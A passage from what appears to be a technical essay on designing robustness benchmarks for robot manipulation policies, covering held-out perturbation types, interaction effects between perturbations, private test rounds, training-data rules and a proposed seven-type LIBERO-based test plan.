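| Stylized-ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix (mixtures of common image changes) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AutoAugment (a learned choice of image changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

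Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored almost the same on ImageNet-C but differed by 4.2 points on the new corruptions. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

Even these averages depended heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten new corruptions, training with Patch Gaussian or AutoAugment would have come within 0.2 points of ordinary training. A designer therefore needs more than a few held-out types and should publish the result for each. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruption types into dissimilar validation and test sets. They consider the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the test corruptions to use for validation.

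Results from existing models can help a designer find perturbation types that a benchmark doesn't cover. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) measures how much robustness to one corruption goes together with robustness to another. Two corruptions, a masked border and an obstruction in the image, overlapped with none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### Held-out types that users could meet

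No policy can withstand every possible change, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited. A designer could always defeat a policy by, say, turning the image upside down and swapping its colours at every step, but a robot's owner would learn nothing useful from that failure.

The held-out types should therefore come from a list of changes that users could plausibly encounter, ideally based on logs of real faults. The list in *LIBERO-MOR* includes splashes on the lens, speech-recognition errors in the instruction, missing joint readings and delayed commands. Suppose a list has twelve types, five of which are open for training. If the designer draws three of the other seven at random, the average gain on those three is an unbiased estimate of the average gain on all seven. Drawing at random also prevents the designer from choosing types that suit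 a favourite method.

### Holding out severities and combinations

A mild perturbation can hide large differences between policies. Under mild motion blur in *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 kept 67.0% of its ordinary success rate and TBD-VLA, another recent policy, kept about 68%. Under strong blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5%, but TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, which shows that the tasks remain possible. Benchmark designers can reserve the strongest severity for the test and supply training data only up to medium severity.

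Combinations are just as easy to reserve. Fei and colleagues measured how perturbations interact with a quantity that they call the compositionality gap. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without perturbations, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second type, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. Then

Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S].

If all four conditions have the same number of episodes, s₁₁/S is the share of all successes that occur with both perturbations present. The product is the share to expect if the perturbations do not interact. Multiplying out gives

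Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S².

The gap is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, meaning the second perturbation removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the first is present. A negative gap means the second removes a larger fraction when the first is present.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of episodes with a shifted camera and 85.8% with a changed background. If its unperturbed rate was 97.1%, as in the main results, the expected rate with both changes is 0.573 × 0.858/0.971 = 50.6%. The actual rate was 37.7%, and Δ is −0.016. The experiment covered six types of perturbation and left out wording. The gap was negative for all 15 pairs of these types and significant at the 5% level for 12. On average, the success rate was about 6.6 points lower than expected.

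The significance test does not account for the grouping of trials by task, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But differences in difficulty between tasks would tend to make the gap positive, since policies often succeed on an easy task under both perturbations. The consistently negative gap is therefore fairly convincing.

The gap has a simpler explanation than the entangled representations inside the policy that Fei and colleagues propose. If a grasp tolerates an error of 2 centimetres and each perturbation adds 1.5, the policy succeeds under either one alone but fails under both. We would therefore expect a negative gap from any policy with a limited margin for error. The gap still matters to users because several things often change at once in a real room.

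A benchmark with seven perturbation types can supply training data with one perturbation at a time and test all 21 pairs. *LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, stacks changes instead. Its first level moves objects slightly, and later levels add larger moves, rearranged scenes, unfamiliar objects and finally reworded instructions. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 65.2% on the first level to 18.0% on the fifth. Stacking may be closer to real use, but it makes failures harder to explain. The 12-point drop at the fourth level could come from the unfamiliar objects alone or from their combination with the rearranged scene. Testing pairs alongside single perturbations can distinguish these two explanations.

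### Keeping part of the test unknown

Once a benchmark publishes its held-out types, developers can train on them, even unintentionally. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to current models, because images collected from the web already contain blur and compression artifacts. High scores on ImageNet-C therefore can't show whether models have become more robust or have just seen the corruptions before. They designed six new distortions as replacements. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these too, so prior exposure probably doesn't explain all the progress.

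LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-RIG, LIBERO-MOR, LIBERO-X and RoboPRO all describe their perturbation types publicly. RoboPRO keeps some types out of its training data. Its training instructions contain only simple paraphrases, while its test also uses five harder kinds of rewording, such as adding irrelevant background or calling bread "the baked item". These lowered success by 6 to 8 points. But because RoboPRO describes them publicly, another developer could now ask a language model for the same kinds of rewording and train on them.

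The easiest protection is to draw new settings for every round of testing, but this reveals only sample overfitting. To catch policies that have fitted the perturbation types, the organizers have to keep some types private and run the policies themselves. Developers would need to hand over their policies' weights, because if a policy ran on its developer's computers, the developer would receive the test images in the first episode.

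Developers can also use scores to infer the private perturbation types. A developer could submit one version trained on fog and another trained on glare, then see which does better. Organizers can limit this by allowing few submissions and reporting only a total score until the round is over. They can then publish the private types, allow training on them and choose new ones for the next round. Scores from different rounds won't be directly comparable, so organizers should run a few reference policies in every round to measure how much the difficulty has changed.

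Secrecy has a serious drawback, which is that it makes errors harder to find. Ide and colleagues discovered the stray text in the LIBERO-Plus instructions because they could inspect and run the benchmark. In a private test, the same fault might have distorted scores for years. Organizers can reduce this risk by having an independent team check the test before the round, including whether every task is still possible. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test files, a short code that changes if the files change. When they release the files after the round, anyone can use the hash to confirm that these are the files behind the scores, and can look for mistakes. A perturbation type should therefore stay private for one round rather than indefinitely.

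### Restricting the training data or requiring disclosure

Private perturbation types reduce the need for rules about training data, but a policy may still have trained on a hidden type by chance. Developers therefore need to disclose their training data so that the organizers can mark such cases. The rules matter more when all types are public, because a high score on a benchmark without such rules may involve none of the transfer that the benchmark is meant to test, as the networks trained inside SimplerEnv showed.

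LIBERO-X supplies a training set of 2,520 human demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five policies on it, and their success rates on the first level ranged from 29.0% for OpenVLA-OFT to 65.2% for π0.5. The fine-tuning data can't explain these differences because all five policies used the same data, but pretraining still could, since fixing the fine-tuning data doesn't control for it.

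They also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data. It succeeded in 0.9% of episodes on the first level, and they conclude that varied motions matter more than the amount of data. The experiment doesn't show this, though it may be true, because the LIBERO-Plus data cover the 40 original LIBERO tasks and this policy had never trained on the tasks in LIBERO-X. A fairer comparison would train both policies on the same LIBERO-X tasks and vary only the diversity of the motions.

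Supplying the data isn't enough if developers can choose which parts to use. RoboPRO provides 16,000 demonstrations, half from clean scenes and half from scenes with obstacles near the robot's path. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on different portions and tested it on 12 tasks:

| Training data | Demonstrations | Success in clean scenes (%) | Success in cluttered scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8,000 | 71.2 | 23.8 |
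| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| Half of each | 8,000 | 77.9 | 50.2 |
| Everything | 16,000 | 78.7 | 51.3 |

With the same number of demonstrations, using cluttered instead of clean scenes changed success under clutter by 31.6 points. Across the full benchmark, the best and worst of the three policies differed by 21 points in cluttered scenes. Each figure in the table comes from 240 episodes and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller differences between the last three rows under clutter could be due to chance.

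A strict rule makes methods easier to compare, but it bars developers from using data that would make a better robot, and it is hard to enforce for pretraining. A benchmark can avoid the choice by keeping two rankings, one for policies fine-tuned on a fixed mix of supplied data and one that allows any data the developer discloses. Both rankings would use the same private test.

### A plan for a seven-type benchmark

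The plan below uses the seven LIBERO-Plus types, with one change. Layout means only a moved target, because added objects share an axis with background. Types that belong together are left out together:

| Training configuration | Types absent from training | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven types | None | 3 |
| No perturbations (control) | All seven | 3 |
| No image changes | Lighting, sensor noise | 3 |
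| No scene changes | Background | 3 |
| No camera changes | Camera viewpoint | 3 |
| No wording changes | Instruction wording | 3 |
| No changed motions | Moved target, starting pose | 3 |

This makes 21 training runs. Each starts from the same weights and uses 8,000 demonstrations and the same number of updates. In every configuration except the control, half of the demonstrations are perturbed, each with one perturbation at mild or medium severity. A scripted controller generates all the demonstrations, including the control's. Replaying existing demonstrations would not work when the target or starting pose is moved, and using replay only for the other perturbation types would make it hard to separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the source of the motions.

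Every trained policy then faces the same test, with five starting arrangements for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks:

| Part of the test | Calculation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 40 × 5 | 200 |
| Single types, mild and medium | 7 × 2 × 40 × 5 | 2,800 |
| Single types, strong | 7 × 40 × 5 | 1,400 |
| All pairs, medium | 21 × 40 × 5 | 4,200 |
| Total per policy | | 8,600 |

The 21 policies need 180,600 episodes in total, less than twice the 105,000 that LIBERO-RIG uses for a single policy.

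For each type, the main result is the gain over the control from training on the other six types, divided by the gain from training on all seven. Suppose the control succeeds in 60% of episodes with a moved camera, the policy trained on all seven types in 85%, and the one trained without camera changes in 65%. The ratio is 5/25, or 0.2. This version of the transfer ratio compares gains on the same type, so it doesn't matter that some types leave more room for improvement than others. The strong severities and the pairs test two further kinds of transfer without extra training.

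Each policy is tested in 600 single-perturbation episodes per type. If success rates are near 60% and vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of about 2.3 points for one type. The plan could therefore detect gains of about 5 points or more on these tasks, but not a gain as small as OFT-Plus's 2.2 points under lighting changes.

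If 21 runs are too many, the designer can keep only the control, the policy trained on all seven types, and the policy trained without changed motions. That takes nine runs and 77,400 episodes, but it measures transfer to only two types.

A private round could then add two types of purely behavioural perturbation, such as heavier objects and delayed commands. LIBERO-Plus has no perturbations of this class. Testing both types at three severities would take 1,200 episodes per policy, plus 200 without perturbations. Each team would submit two versions of its policy, one trained with perturbations and one without, so that the organizers can measure the gain. The total would be 2,800 episodes per team.
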